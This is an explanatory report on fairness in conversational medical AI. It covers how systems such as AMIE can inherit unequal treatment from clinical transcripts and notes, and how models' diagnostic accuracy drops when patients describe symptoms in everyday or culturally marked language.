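# Conversational medical AI that adapts to each patient without repeating old inequities

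## What conversational medical AI does, and what fair personalisation means

Conversational medical AI is software that talks with patients about their health, by text or by voice. Most current systems run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce the next words of a conversation. A patient describes a symptom in ordinary language, answers questions and gets an explanation or advice. Because the conversation has no fixed form, the system can adjust its questions and wording to each person, but it can also treat two people with the same illness differently when neither their illness nor their needs justify it.

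Some of these systems work for a clinic. A history-taker interviews the patient about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, and may also suggest diagnoses. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, January 2024) introduced one such system, Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). A triage adviser has the narrower job of advising how urgently the patient needs care, from an ambulance now to rest at home. It can err by advising too little urgency (under-triage) or too much (over-triage).

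People use consumer health chatbots directly, usually with no clinician involved, as when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes chatbots that answer one question at a time from personal systems that draw on a user's records and wearable devices over months. It ranks general health education and preparing for an appointment as lower risk than advising on medicines, interpreting possible diagnoses and telling someone when to seek care. A single conversation can cover the whole range. For example, someone may open a chatbot to understand a lab result and, ten minutes later, ask it whether to go to hospital.

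### How many people use them

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* noted. These are the company's own counts, and they define health broadly, including people building an exercise routine as well as people with chest pain.

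In May 2026 the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The share was about three in ten across income and education groups, and higher among Hispanic than among White adults. In June, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) and found that younger people and Asian Americans were especially likely to turn to chatbots for health.

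For most of these people, the chatbot supplements a doctor. More than half of recent users told West Health (2026) and the pollster Gallup that they turned to AI before or after a visit. Others have trouble seeing a doctor. In a March 2026 poll that KFF cites, 19% of people who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or of an appointment. OpenAI counts nearly 600,000 health messages a week from underserved rural communities in the United States, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). A chatbot that works badly for people with little access to care does more damage, since they are the least likely to have a doctor who will catch its errors.

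### From message to reply

Suppose a patient types, "My chest feels tight when I take the stairs." The patient has chosen to mention the stairs but not, say, a father who died young of a heart attack. What happens next depends on how the system interprets the message and whether it asks for the missing information.

AMIE handled each message by running the model several times in sequence, which Tu and colleagues call a chain of reasoning. In the first run, it summarised the symptoms the patient had reported or denied, along with medical, family and social history and demographic details. It then drew up a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), noted which missing facts would narrow the list, and rated its confidence and the urgency of the case. Next, it drafted a reply with further questions. The draft directed the patient to an emergency room if the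 case looked dangerous, and presented the possible diagnoses if AMIE was confident enough. In the last run, AMIE revised the draft to remove factual errors and repetition, show empathy and set the text out clearly before the patient saw it. AMIE then added the patient's answer to the conversation record and repeated the process.

Two features of this design matter for fairness. First, the model receives demographic details at the start, along with the symptoms. It needs them because age and sex change how likely many diseases are, but they also make it possible for the model to treat patients differently because of their group when nothing about the illness justifies it. Second, the early turns carry most of the information. When Tu and colleagues cut conversations short at different points and had AMIE diagnose from what remained, accuracy levelled off within the first ten turns. If the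 system misreads a patient's opening messages, that patient may therefore lose the most useful part of the consultation.

Some consumer products add memory. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can draw on connected medical records and data from Apple's Health app, including medicines, lab results, recent visits and sleep. By default it asks before using this data, though users can turn the prompts off. It can also form memories from health conversations and use them in later ones, but it can't form them directly from the connected records. OpenAI warns that a record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. Memory saves patients from repeating themselves, but it can also carry old mistakes about them into later answers.

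### The problem as Google's researchers put it

Tu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that doctors communicate differently on average depending on a patient's race, and that their communication with Black patients was less patient-centred and less warm in tone. Other studies had found that doctors' style and the length of the conversation varied with gender. Because AMIE's training included transcripts of real consultations, Tu and colleagues saw a "non-negligible risk" that a dialogue system would replicate or amplify such habits. They also saw an opportunity to design systems that are "more inclusive, and more personalized to the individual patient's needs".

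The two halves of that statement conflict more than the paper suggests. To personalise, a system has to notice differences between patients and act on them, which is also how a biased doctor goes wrong.

The study could not establish how AMIE itself behaved in this respect, though its design was careful in other ways. Twenty trained actors played 149 patient scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. For each scenario, the actor held one text consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without being told which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. All of these results compare AMIE with doctors, and none compares how AMIE treated different groups of patients. The authors state that their protocol had limited ability to detect problems of fairness and bias.

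The study came closest to comparing patient groups when it compared consultations held in Canada and India. Both AMIE and the doctors diagnosed more accurately in Canada, but the differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared in 40 scenarios that actors performed in both countries. This is mildly reassuring about location, but we can learn little from it about language, schooling or income, because the actors were medical students, resident doctors and nurse practitioners. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that such people may describe symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than real patients would.

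This weakens one of the paper's more interesting findings. AMIE diagnosed about as well from the doctors' conversations as from its own, so the authors concluded that it matched doctors at gathering information and beat them at interpreting it. But the study supports the match in gathering information only for patients who know what information a doctor needs, and it has no evidence either way for patients who don't.

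AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that newer models have long since surpassed. A stronger model would not have fixed the gap in the study, which lay in who played the patients and what the raters compared. Tu and colleagues considered a comprehensive fairness benchmark written in advance "practically infeasible" because there are so many cultures, languages and local medical needs. They recommended that patients from many groups and experts in health equity help design the evaluations.

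### Personalisation, inclusion and inherited inequity

Personalisation means changing the questions, wording or advice to suit one patient's needs, preferences and circumstances. For example, a system might explain a diagnosis in shorter sentences to a patient who asks for them, or leave out an exercise that is unsuitable for a patient with a bad knee.

A conversational medical AI is inclusive if it works about equally well for patients who differ in language, literacy, disability, culture or financial means. Inclusion is a property of the system across all its users, so it can't be judged from a single conversation. A chatbot that tailors its advice well only for people who write long, fluent messages is personalised but not inclusive. Failing to adapt can also hurt people. Xie and colleagues list advice that fits badly with a patient's language, culture, disability or income among the risks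 of personal health systems.

Money also affects inclusion. Liu and Liu, in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (2026), warn of a "digital inverse care law", under which the people with the greatest health needs get weaker tools because the better ones require a subscription. At its July 2026 launch, ChatGPT's health feature gave paying users access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health, while free users had GPT-5.5 Instant. This difference may matter less than it sounds, because the free model had performed about as well on OpenAI's most challenging health evaluations as the company's frontier reasoning models of the time. The concern remains, though, because such a gap can reopen with each new release.

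An inherited inequity is an unjustified difference in treatment that a system learns from records or dialogues of past care. It can occur in a conversation even when the diagnosis is correct. Liu and Liu point out that models that generate text can carry bias in their tone, in how they frame a problem and in which option they put first. They cite a case in which GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommended surgery for White patients and more conservative treatment for Black patients whose clinical details were otherwise identical. They also cite a 2025 review that found demographic bias in 22 of 24 studies. Researchers who look for such differences therefore usually find some, but we cannot tell from this count how large the differences were or whether current models still show them. To call an unequal answer inherited, one has to trace the inequality to the material the model learned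 from.

That definition depends heavily on the word "unjustified", because doctors rightly treat a pregnant patient differently from one who is not. Deciding which differences are unjustified requires an idea of fair treatment, and at least three are in common use: the same treatment for every patient, equally good results for every patient, and treatment fitted to each patient's need.

### Two patients with the same chest pain

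Two hypothetical patients, Carol and Linh, are both fifty-eight. For three days, each has felt a tightness across her chest when climbing stairs, which fades after a few minutes' rest. New chest pain on effort can be a sign of a narrowed heart artery, so we assume a good doctor would want each woman examined today. Carol speaks fluent English and has a car. Linh speaks mainly Vietnamese, writes a little English and has no car, and the last bus has gone.

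A system that treats both patients identically asks them the same questions in the same English and ends with the same sentence, telling them to go to an emergency department today. This standard is the easiest to check because an auditor only has to compare two transcripts. But it serves Linh badly. She may write "chest pain, very tired" without mentioning the stairs, the most important detail, and she has no way to get to the emergency department.

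If the aim is equally good results, both women should see a doctor by tonight, and the system has to do more for Linh to make that happen. It asks its questions in Vietnamese, checks what she meant by her answer about the stairs, and helps her find a ride or, if there is none, tells her to call an ambulance. Her conversation is longer than Carol's and ends in different advice, which an auditor who demanded identical treatment would mark as a fault.

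Fitting treatment to need often leads to equal results, since Linh needs an interpreter and transport and Carol needs neither. But a system can meet one standard without meeting the other. If Linh lives two hours from a hospital and Carol ten minutes, Linh may still do worse with treatment that fits her need, because a chatbot can't change how far she lives from care. A system could also equalise results by giving Carol vaguer advice until she fares as badly as Linh. This is called levelling down, and it leaves Carol's need unmet without helping Linh.

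It is even harder to decide how Linh's circumstances should change the advice itself. She has no transport, so she could not get help quickly if her pain worsened overnight. A cautious doctor might therefore send her in by ambulance now and let Carol wait for an appointment this evening. A system could instead treat Linh's lack of transport as a reason to offer her a telephone appointment next week, because she can manage that. Both replies are personalised, but the telephone appointment limits Linh to the care she can easily reach, when her symptoms call for the ambulance. If patients like Linh have usually had to settle for later appointments, the records of past care will mostly contain later appointments for them.

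## How unequal consultations between people enter the model

Recordings of visits show how much a doctor let a patient talk, and notes show the words the doctor chose to describe that patient afterwards. Developers train models on both, so a model can learn habits that recur in either and repeat them with patients those doctors never met.

### What recordings of visits show

Researchers usually study such habits by having a trained listener divide a recorded visit into statements that each express a complete thought, then sort them by type. The widely used Roter Interaction Analysis System has 37 types, from medical questions to expressions of concern. Researchers use the counts to calculate two measures. Verbal dominance is the number of statements by the clinician divided by the number by the patient. The patient-centredness ratio has as its numerator talk about feelings and daily life,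 the patient's questions, and the clinician's efforts to encourage the patient to talk. Its denominator is talk about symptoms, tests and treatment.

*Patient race/ethnicity and quality of patient-physician communication during medical visits* (Johnson, Roter and colleagues, 2004) compared audiotaped visits from 1998 and 2002 between 458 African American and White patients and 61 physicians in and around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia. Physicians were 23% more verbally dominant with African American patients than with White patients, and their communication was 33% less patient-centred. Raters also judged both patients' and physicians' emotional tone less positive in visits with African American patients.

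*Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations* (Lowe, Beach and colleagues, 2025) replicates only part of this. The study coded 153 visits at Johns Hopkins clinics between 2016 and 2023, most of them about removing a child's tonsils or adenoids. Clinicians made 1.8 statements for each statement by a Black parent and 1.4 for each by a White parent. Visits lasted about as long in both groups. The patient-centredness ratio was also the same, although the researchers had expected it to be lower with Black parents.

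The ratio rises if the clinician talks more or the parent talks less, so the gap of 0.4 could have come from either. In the raw figures it came mostly from the parents, because Black parents made about 27 fewer statements per visit, while the clinicians' totals did not differ significantly. The gap in verbal dominance remained after the researchers adjusted for education, insurance, age and gender. The adjustment for education matters because far more of the White parents had a university degree, which might have made them readier to speak.

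A parent may say little because the clinician gives her no chance to speak, because earlier doctors dismissed her, or because she has few questions about a routine operation. Counting her statements can't distinguish between these reasons. Some other studies offer more evidence about the causes. In one that Lowe and colleagues cite, Black patients with HIV brought up their emotions less often than White patients did, but clinicians were also more likely to block the subject. In another, physicians who scored higher on a test of unconscious racial bias dominated their conversations with Black patients more. This links the pattern to attitudes across a group of doctors, but it can't establish why any one visit went as it did.

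A doctor's motive makes little difference to a model that learns to continue transcripts. It matters more whether the pattern shows in the words, since a text model has no access to the doctor's face or tone of voice. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals from the Content of Clinical Conversations*, using recordings of 782 primary care visits from 2002 to 2006. They trained a language model on 91 visits that a human observer had rated for qualities such as warmth, then applied it to transcripts of the other 691. The model rated providers as warmer, more engaged and more attentive with white patients.

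This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 33 of the 782 patients were African American, so the researchers pooled everyone who was not white into a single group. The speech recognition software also disagreed with human transcribers on more than 40% of words, although the true error rate may be lower because the human transcripts had details removed for privacy. The model's reported accuracy of about 90% overstates how well it performs, because for many of the qualities nearly all the visits fell into the same class.

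### Gender on both sides of the conversation

The doctor's gender matters as well as the patient's. *Female physicians: trends and likely impacts on healthcare in Israel* summarises two reviews of earlier studies, which found that women doctors communicated in a more patient-centred way than men and held longer visits. The reviews also found that patients told women doctors more about their bodies and their lives. The style a model learns from transcripts may therefore depend on which doctors agreed to be recorded.

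The evidence on the patient's gender is weaker because much of it comes from people's recollections rather than recordings. In a Dubai survey, *Barriers to effective communication between family physicians and patients* (2018), a larger share of women than of men said that the physician had given them no chance to talk and had not fully understood their problem. More than three quarters of the family physicians in those clinics were women. Staff and students interviewed for *Disparities in patient-resident physician communication and counseling* (2023) described trainee doctors explaining a woman's treatment to the man accompanying her.

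*Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?* (2008) reports an argument that men describe symptoms bluntly and press for treatment, while women more often describe them vaguely and hesitate over risky measures such as surgery. If that is right, a transcript in which a woman gets less decisive advice could reflect the doctor's bias, the patient's real preference, or the doctor mistaking her hesitation for refusal, and a model trained on the transcript gets the advice without the reason for it.

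### What clinicians write down

Researchers can study far larger samples using written medical notes. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, examined 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre. They looked for fifteen descriptors, such as "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant", and trained a classifier to separate criticism of a patient from harmless uses such as "non-compliant balloon". After adjustment for illness, insurance and other characteristics, Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients of having a negative descriptor in their notes. Only 8.2% of all patients had at least one.

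Sun and colleagues caution that the words need not mean the writer was prejudiced. A doctor may write "noncompliant" about someone who could not afford the medicine simply because that is the usual word. It still makes a lack of money look like the patient's fault, and a model trained on the note cannot recover the real reason.

Sun and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that clinicians had typed only 18% of the text in hospital progress notes and had imported most of the rest from earlier documents. One doctor's irritated remark on the day of admission can therefore appear in the data many times. Such remarks can also affect care. In an experiment with invented patient charts, clinicians who read stigmatising language planned less aggressive pain treatment than those who read a neutral version. A chatbot connected to a patient's health records could encounter the same words during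 a conversation, even if it had never been trained on them.

Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, 2025) searched 13 million clinical notes for wording that casts doubt on a patient's honesty ("claims", "insists") or ability to give an accurate history ("poor historian"). Fewer than 1% of notes contained any. The odds of such wording were 1.29 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, and the difference was larger for doubts about ability than for doubts about honesty. Notes about Asian patients were less likely to contain such wording than notes about White patients. Terms for drug-seeking were an exception, appearing less often in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else.

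The authors say these explicit phrases are only a small part of how doctors express doubt, since doctors can also use quotation marks or a pointed "she states". That is plausible, but their count can't establish it. The size of the bias, and even its direction, also depends on which words are counted. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (2022), which used a broader measure on 1.8 million critical care records, found that words for negative emotions were slightly rarer in records of Black patients (1.39% of words) than in those of White patients (1.42%).

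The gap in negative descriptors also depends on which patients one compares. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) returned to the Chicago records to study patients with sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder that doctors often treat with opioids. Nearly all of the 243 patients with the disease were Black. Negative descriptors appeared in 15% of notes about them, 14% of notes about patients with opioid use disorder, 7% of notes about Black patients without sickle cell disease, and 3% of notes about patients who were not Black and had none of the conditions under study.

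Across the whole sample, a diagnosis of opioid use disorder raised the chance of a negative descriptor 1.4 times as much as being Black did. Only about a third of the sickle cell patients had this diagnosis, so the study suggests that clinicians may confuse needing opioids with being addicted to them. However, it compared diagnoses, not how much opioid medicine each patient took. Race still had a substantial effect of its own. The study used the same hospital's records from the same months as Sun and colleagues, so it refines their result but doesn't independently confirm it. Checking a model only for differences between Black and White patients could miss the group that clinicians described most negatively.

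### Routes from the clinic into the model

Unequal treatment can enter a language model at each stage of training. The model first trains on text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and often adjust it again using people's ratings of its answers.

*Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) describes how models absorb bias from web text. A model learns which words occur together, and stereotypes partly consist of such associations. In 2021, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used violent wording in 66 of 100 attempts to complete a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place. Keeling also warns of "semantic haze", his term for a model's vaguer grasp of subjects that its training text seldom covers. A teenager whose question about a relationship depends on Islamic marriage customs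 may get poor advice because the model has seen little text about those customs. Filtering offensive material out of the data can worsen the haze, since a list of banned words may also remove the forums where gay and transgender people discuss their lives.

Some earlier dialogue systems learned from messages on commercial chat platforms. Tu and colleagues point out that doctors and patients may interact differently there than in a private consultation. Such data also exclude people who never write to a doctor online.

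A model trained on people's ratings can pick up the raters' judgement. For LaMDA, an earlier Google dialogue model, paid crowdworkers held conversations with the system and labelled its inappropriate answers, and the developers trained it on those labels. Keeling objects that people find only the faults they think to look for, and that patients and clinicians with different worldviews disagree about what is appropriate. Raters may also reward the wrong quality. Tu and colleagues suspect that AMIE earned some of its high ratings for empathy because its replies were longer and more neatly structured than the doctors'. A model trained on such ratings might learn to write at length, which would suit fluent readers better than people who struggle with text. This last step is conjecture, but it could happen even if no rater were prejudiced.

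### AMIE's transcripts and its practice patients

AMIE combined several of these routes. Its training data included exam questions, model answers and 65 summaries of hospital notes, but the main source of real conversation was a set of 98,919 transcripts. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the later journal version of the AMIE paper, that the transcripts came from in-person visits to more than 1,000 US clinicians over ten years. The researchers trained AMIE on nine tenths of the transcripts and kept the rest for validation. AMIE had to predict the doctor's or patient's next turn from the conversation so far.

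Suppose the doctors in these transcripts asked fewer open questions of patients who spoke in a certain way. Training does not distinguish a good doctor's habits from a bad doctor's, so it would push AMIE towards asking such patients closed questions, because a closed question would be the better prediction of what the doctor said next.

Training AMIE to predict only turns of at least 30 characters may have had a side effect. Many of the small remarks that the Roter system counts as drawing a patient out, such as "Right" or "Does that make sense?", are shorter than that. They were included in the earlier conversation given to AMIE as context, but it was never trained to produce them as standalone turns.

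To check the transcripts for unequal treatment, an auditor would have to sort them by patient group and compare, for instance, the doctors' verbal dominance in each. But the company that licensed the transcripts had de-identified them, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this reduced the information available on patients' demographics, social and economic circumstances, and clinics. Some demographic details remained in the accompanying data, though the paper does not specify which. Without labels for race, income or language, nobody can make the comparison directly. The model can learn from how people talk without such labels, so de-identification may hinder auditing more than training.

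Real transcripts were also messy and covered too few diseases, so the researchers had AMIE generate more conversations through self-play, in which a program improves by practising against copies of itself. For each disease, the researchers retrieved 60 web passages on its symptoms, who gets it and how doctors manage it, and AMIE used them to write short descriptions of imaginary patients. It then played three parts in an online consultation: a patient who answered honestly, an empathetic doctor who asked at most two questions at a time, and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over.

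A fourth copy of AMIE, which knew the correct diagnosis, acted as critic and told the doctor how to improve. The doctor then started over with the same patient. After two rounds, the researchers discarded conversations that had failed to reach an accurate diagnosis and trained AMIE further on the rest. The improved version then went through the same process. Each cycle produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

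Self-play could in principle avoid the habits of busy doctors recorded in the transcripts, because the simulated doctor follows written instructions to be courteous and thorough. The researchers also searched for the range of people who get each disease, so that the simulated patients would not all come from one group. But AMIE had learned both roles partly from the real transcripts before self-play began, and it may have carried those habits into the simulated consultations. The critic assessed the doctor's empathy, accuracy, concise questions and progress towards the diagnosis. It did this for one patient at a time, but unequal treatment can be seen only by comparing patients.

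The practice patients were also unusually easy to interview. The same model wrote both the questions and the answers, and the simulated patient was told to be honest and ask any questions that came up. Discarding failed conversations could have narrowed the range of patients further. If the practice doctor missed the diagnosis more often in patients who expressed themselves poorly, the filter removed more of the conversations AMIE needed to learn from. The paper does not test this possibility, but in separate simulations AMIE handled many personality types and diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy.

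All this establishes how AMIE could have inherited unequal treatment, and not that it did.

### An experiment with race removed from the notes

The obvious precaution is to delete mentions of a patient's race before training. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested how well that works in *Write It Like You See It*. They collected over four million nursing notes on nearly 58,000 Black and White patients at one hospital in Boston and one in New York. They removed words that named a patient's race, such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". In the New York notes, they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names that could reveal race.

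They then trained models to guess each patient's race from what was left. The best model scored 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient.

Some clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and high blood pressure. Others were cultural, with "kosher" and "Russian" pointing to White patients and "Baptist" to Black ones. "Bruising" and "reddened" also pointed to White patients, possibly because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. Even among married women, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In one test, adding the words "loving and caring" about a patient's family changed a model's prediction from Black to White. When the researchers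 removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the score in Boston fell only to 0.73.

Physicians were less accurate than the model. Forty-two of them each read ten of the redacted notes, guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described most of their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that a human supervisor would be unlikely to notice a model relying on race. The physicians' uncertainty is informative, but the choice of notes made the comparison with the model unfair. The researchers had picked four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model did no better than chance on those ten notes either.

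Finally, the researchers tested whether hidden clues could carry unequal treatment into a model's advice. They took real notes on 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and invented a medical condition, which they randomly assigned to half of each group. They then invented a biased treatment history. In one version, 80% of White patients with the condition received the treatment, compared with 70% of Black patients with the condition.

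The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict who had received the treatment from the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition. In the invented history, words more common in notes about Black patients went with a slightly lower chance of treatment, so the model learned to count those words against treatment. For patients outside the training data, it recommended the treatment to Black patients about 3 percentage points less often than to White patients. When the researchers widened the gap in the invented history from 10 points to 30, the gap in the model's recommendations grew to nearly 10 points.

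Because the condition occurred at random, no medical difference could explain the result. The model reproduced only about a third of the bias, which Adam and colleagues attribute to its imperfect ability to infer race. A modern language model that picks up subtler clues might reproduce more. But the researchers planted the bias themselves, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect in any real medical chatbot.

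### Why deleting labels and balancing data fall short

The gap remained in that experiment even though the labels had been removed. Deleting more words would mean losing terms such as "sickle", "hypertension" and "bruising", which a system needs in order to treat people properly. A model with no information about race could not act on it, but clues to race appear throughout the text, and each further deletion removes medical detail.

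A second common remedy is representative data, meaning data with enough patients from every group. It solves one problem, which Keeling illustrates with a blood sugar measure that predicts strokes more strongly in women over 55 than in younger women. A model trained on too few older women would underestimate their risk, and adding more of them to the data would help.

Adam and colleagues' simulated data contained as many Black patients as White ones, with the condition equally common in both groups, yet the model still learned the gap. Keeling explains why equal numbers may not prevent this. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will become violent, and its clinicians write "resists" or "non-compliant" more readily about Black patients who behave no differently from others. The model will then overestimate the danger those patients pose, even though every group is represented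 and every outcome is recorded correctly, because the descriptions are distorted. Adding more notes by the same clinicians would only reinforce the distortion.

What the model learns to predict matters as much as whose records it learns from. Keeling recalls an American program that offered extra care to patients whose predicted medical costs were high. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The model predicted spending, but the program needed a measure of illness. The treatment experiment has the same flaw by design. If its model had learned to predict who had the condition instead of whom doctors had treated, the wording of the notes would not have improved its predictions, and there would have been no gap to learn.

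Developers can often find such a target for a diagnosis, as AMIE's developers did when they checked practice conversations against a known disease. It is much harder to say what a doctor should have asked a hesitant patient next, or how much room the doctor should have left for the answer. For qualities like empathy, Tu and colleagues relied on the judgement of clinical experts on their team, and described the resulting criteria as more subjective than diagnostic accuracy.

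## Understanding patients who do not write like clinicians

A conversational system learns about each new patient mainly from the words the patient types. Developers usually test medical models on cases written in clinical language, in which a patient "denies" hallucinations and "reports progressive anomia" (a growing difficulty in naming things). Patients describe the same facts in everyday words, mixed with worries about money, work and family. Unless a developer adds a separate step to extract the medical facts first, a language model bases its answer on all the words together, so a different wording of the same facts can lead to a different answer.

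### A shopkeeper with dementia, in three voices

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) gives the example of a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has grown irritable and rude to customers over eight months. He forgets things, mismanages his money and struggles to name ordinary objects, and he has accused a customer of using black magic on his shop. He has no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, another name for frontotemporal dementia, which often affects behaviour and language first. The most tempting wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, whose typical signs include visual hallucinations.

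Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper talks of duty and prayer, complains that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds", and says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Only 2 of the 11 models chose Pick's disease for this version, while 8 chose Lewy body dementia. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models treated the shopkeeper's denial of hallucinations as a report of them.

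The third version suggests that this explanation, though plausible, is incomplete. In the socioeconomic version, the man is afraid of losing the shop, complains that the fee for seeing a doctor wipes out a week's profit, and says that he "ain't seeing things". He mentions no phantoms or spirits. Yet the models' answers split exactly as they had for the cultural version, with 8 for Lewy body dementia, 2 for Pick's disease and 1 for Huntington's disease. The model that wrote this retelling had even appended the complete original exam question, which rules out hallucinations in ordinary medical language. Something the two patient versions share, such as their length or first-person storytelling, probably contributed too.

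### The same comparison across 1,000 cases

Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They had a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retell each case in three voices: a clinical one, a socioeconomic one with many references to money and job troubles, and a cultural one that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. They told the model not to name any demographic group. An automated check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact, and three physicians who read 300 of them found no fact missing or altered.

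Twelve open models (models that anyone can download and run) then answered the questions. On average, they got 63.5% right in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. Errors rose by 26%, from 36.5% of answers in the clinical voice to an average of 46.2% in the two patient voices. All 12 models did worse in both patient voices than in the clinical voice. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by at least as much in the patient voices.

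The retellings differed in more than voice, though. The patient versions averaged 261 and 301 words, against 117 for the clinical ones. Most of them added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, and about half gave no age in figures. The penalty was nearly the same for shorter and longer retellings, and it did not grow with the number of added details. A missing age explained a small part of it. In the 106 questions where both patient versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, the penalty was 6.5 points, compared with 9.6 overall. It was 6.8 points in 84 socioeconomic retellings that, like the shopkeeper's, contained the entire original question. These subsets are small, but they suggest that the 9.6-point figure somewhat overstates the effect of voice alone.

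The effects of two other differences between the patient voices and the clinical voice remain untested. Gemini wrote the patient voices at a higher "temperature", which makes a model's text more varied, and in the first person rather than the third. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings. They also warn that the voices are invented. The physicians rated the cultural voice the least realistic of the three, and nobody from the communities it evokes checked whether people there talk that way. Real patients might be easier to understand than the invented shopkeeper, or harder, because they can leave facts out.

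### Remedies, and closing a gap by making everyone worse off

Singh and colleagues tested several remedies on the 11 models that could carry out all of them. Two changed the prompt, telling the model either to reason step by step before answering or to ignore how the patient describes the symptoms. The others changed what the model reasoned from. With a fixed form, the model filled in fields such as age, symptoms and test results, then answered from the form alone. With rewriting, it turned the patient's account into a clinical vignette, then answered from that. In the table, the patient-voice column averages the socioeconomic and cultural voices.

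| Remedy tested by Singh and colleagues | Clinical voice, % correct | Patient voices, % correct | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Fixed form | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Fixed form with extra reasoning and medical tools | 53.5 | 49.5 | 4.0 |
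| Rewriting as a clinical vignette | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

The form with extra tools produced the smallest gap between the clinical and patient voices, but also the lowest accuracy in both. An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose this form, even though it levels down, giving every group of patients worse answers than no remedy would. The plain form also levelled down, narrowing the gap only because accuracy fell by 8 points in the clinical voice and by about 3 in the patient voices. The instruction to ignore the patient's voice barely changed accuracy in the patient voices and lowered it by 1.3 points in the clinical voice.

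Rewriting halved the gap mostly by helping the patient voices, which gained 3.9 points while the clinical voice lost 1.2. In the dementia case, it raised the number of models choosing Pick's disease from 2 back to 8 for the cultural version, but only to 5 for the socioeconomic one. Part of the average gain came from giving the second step the exam's original question sentence, which many patient versions had reworded. On the 207 questions where both patient versions already contained that sentence, rewriting still cut the gap by 3.3 points.

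Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in the patient voices to 58.6%, the same as rewriting did. It also raised accuracy in the clinical voice, which rewriting did not, so rewriting left a smaller gap between them. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that prompting "barely helps" is therefore true of the gap but misleading about patients. If the aim is to give patients who write in everyday language more correct answers, the two remedies work equally well, and step-by-step reasoning works better for everyone else. The obvious next experiment is to combine them, as Singh and colleagues suggest.

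The fixed form did badly largely because it lost information. By an automated count, it kept 72–73% of the facts in the patient versions, while rewriting kept 81–84%. The form had no fields for remedies the patient had tried or for exposures, such as to chemicals, so adding them might improve the results.

Rewriting patients' accounts can both lose and invent facts. In 34% of the rewritten accounts, the model gave a numerical age that the patient had not, typically off by about eight years. Models invented a vital sign, lab value or dose in 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites and 19% of the cultural ones, with rates ranging from 5% in the best model to 39% in the worst. They also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies", which could be dangerous if the patient has an allergy they haven't yet mentioned. Singh and colleagues recommend restricting rewrites to values in the original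 and keeping the patient's own account visible to the clinician.

The second recommendation also matters because a system's advice has to draw on the patient's original account, even though a rewrite can help it work out what is wrong. The researchers told the models to drop financial worries, insurance and family pressures from the rewrite. That makes sense for an exam question about a diagnosis, but a system that did the same to Linh's messages would delete the missing car and the last bus, which it needs to know about to advise her.

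Clinicians may also decide differently when they read only a model's summary. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had medical students judge cases in their original form and as GPT-4 summaries of simulated consultations. With the summaries, the students agreed less with one another, recommended more care at home and ordered fewer tests. Summarizing did not necessarily cause these differences, because some information from the original cases may never have come up in the simulated consultations.

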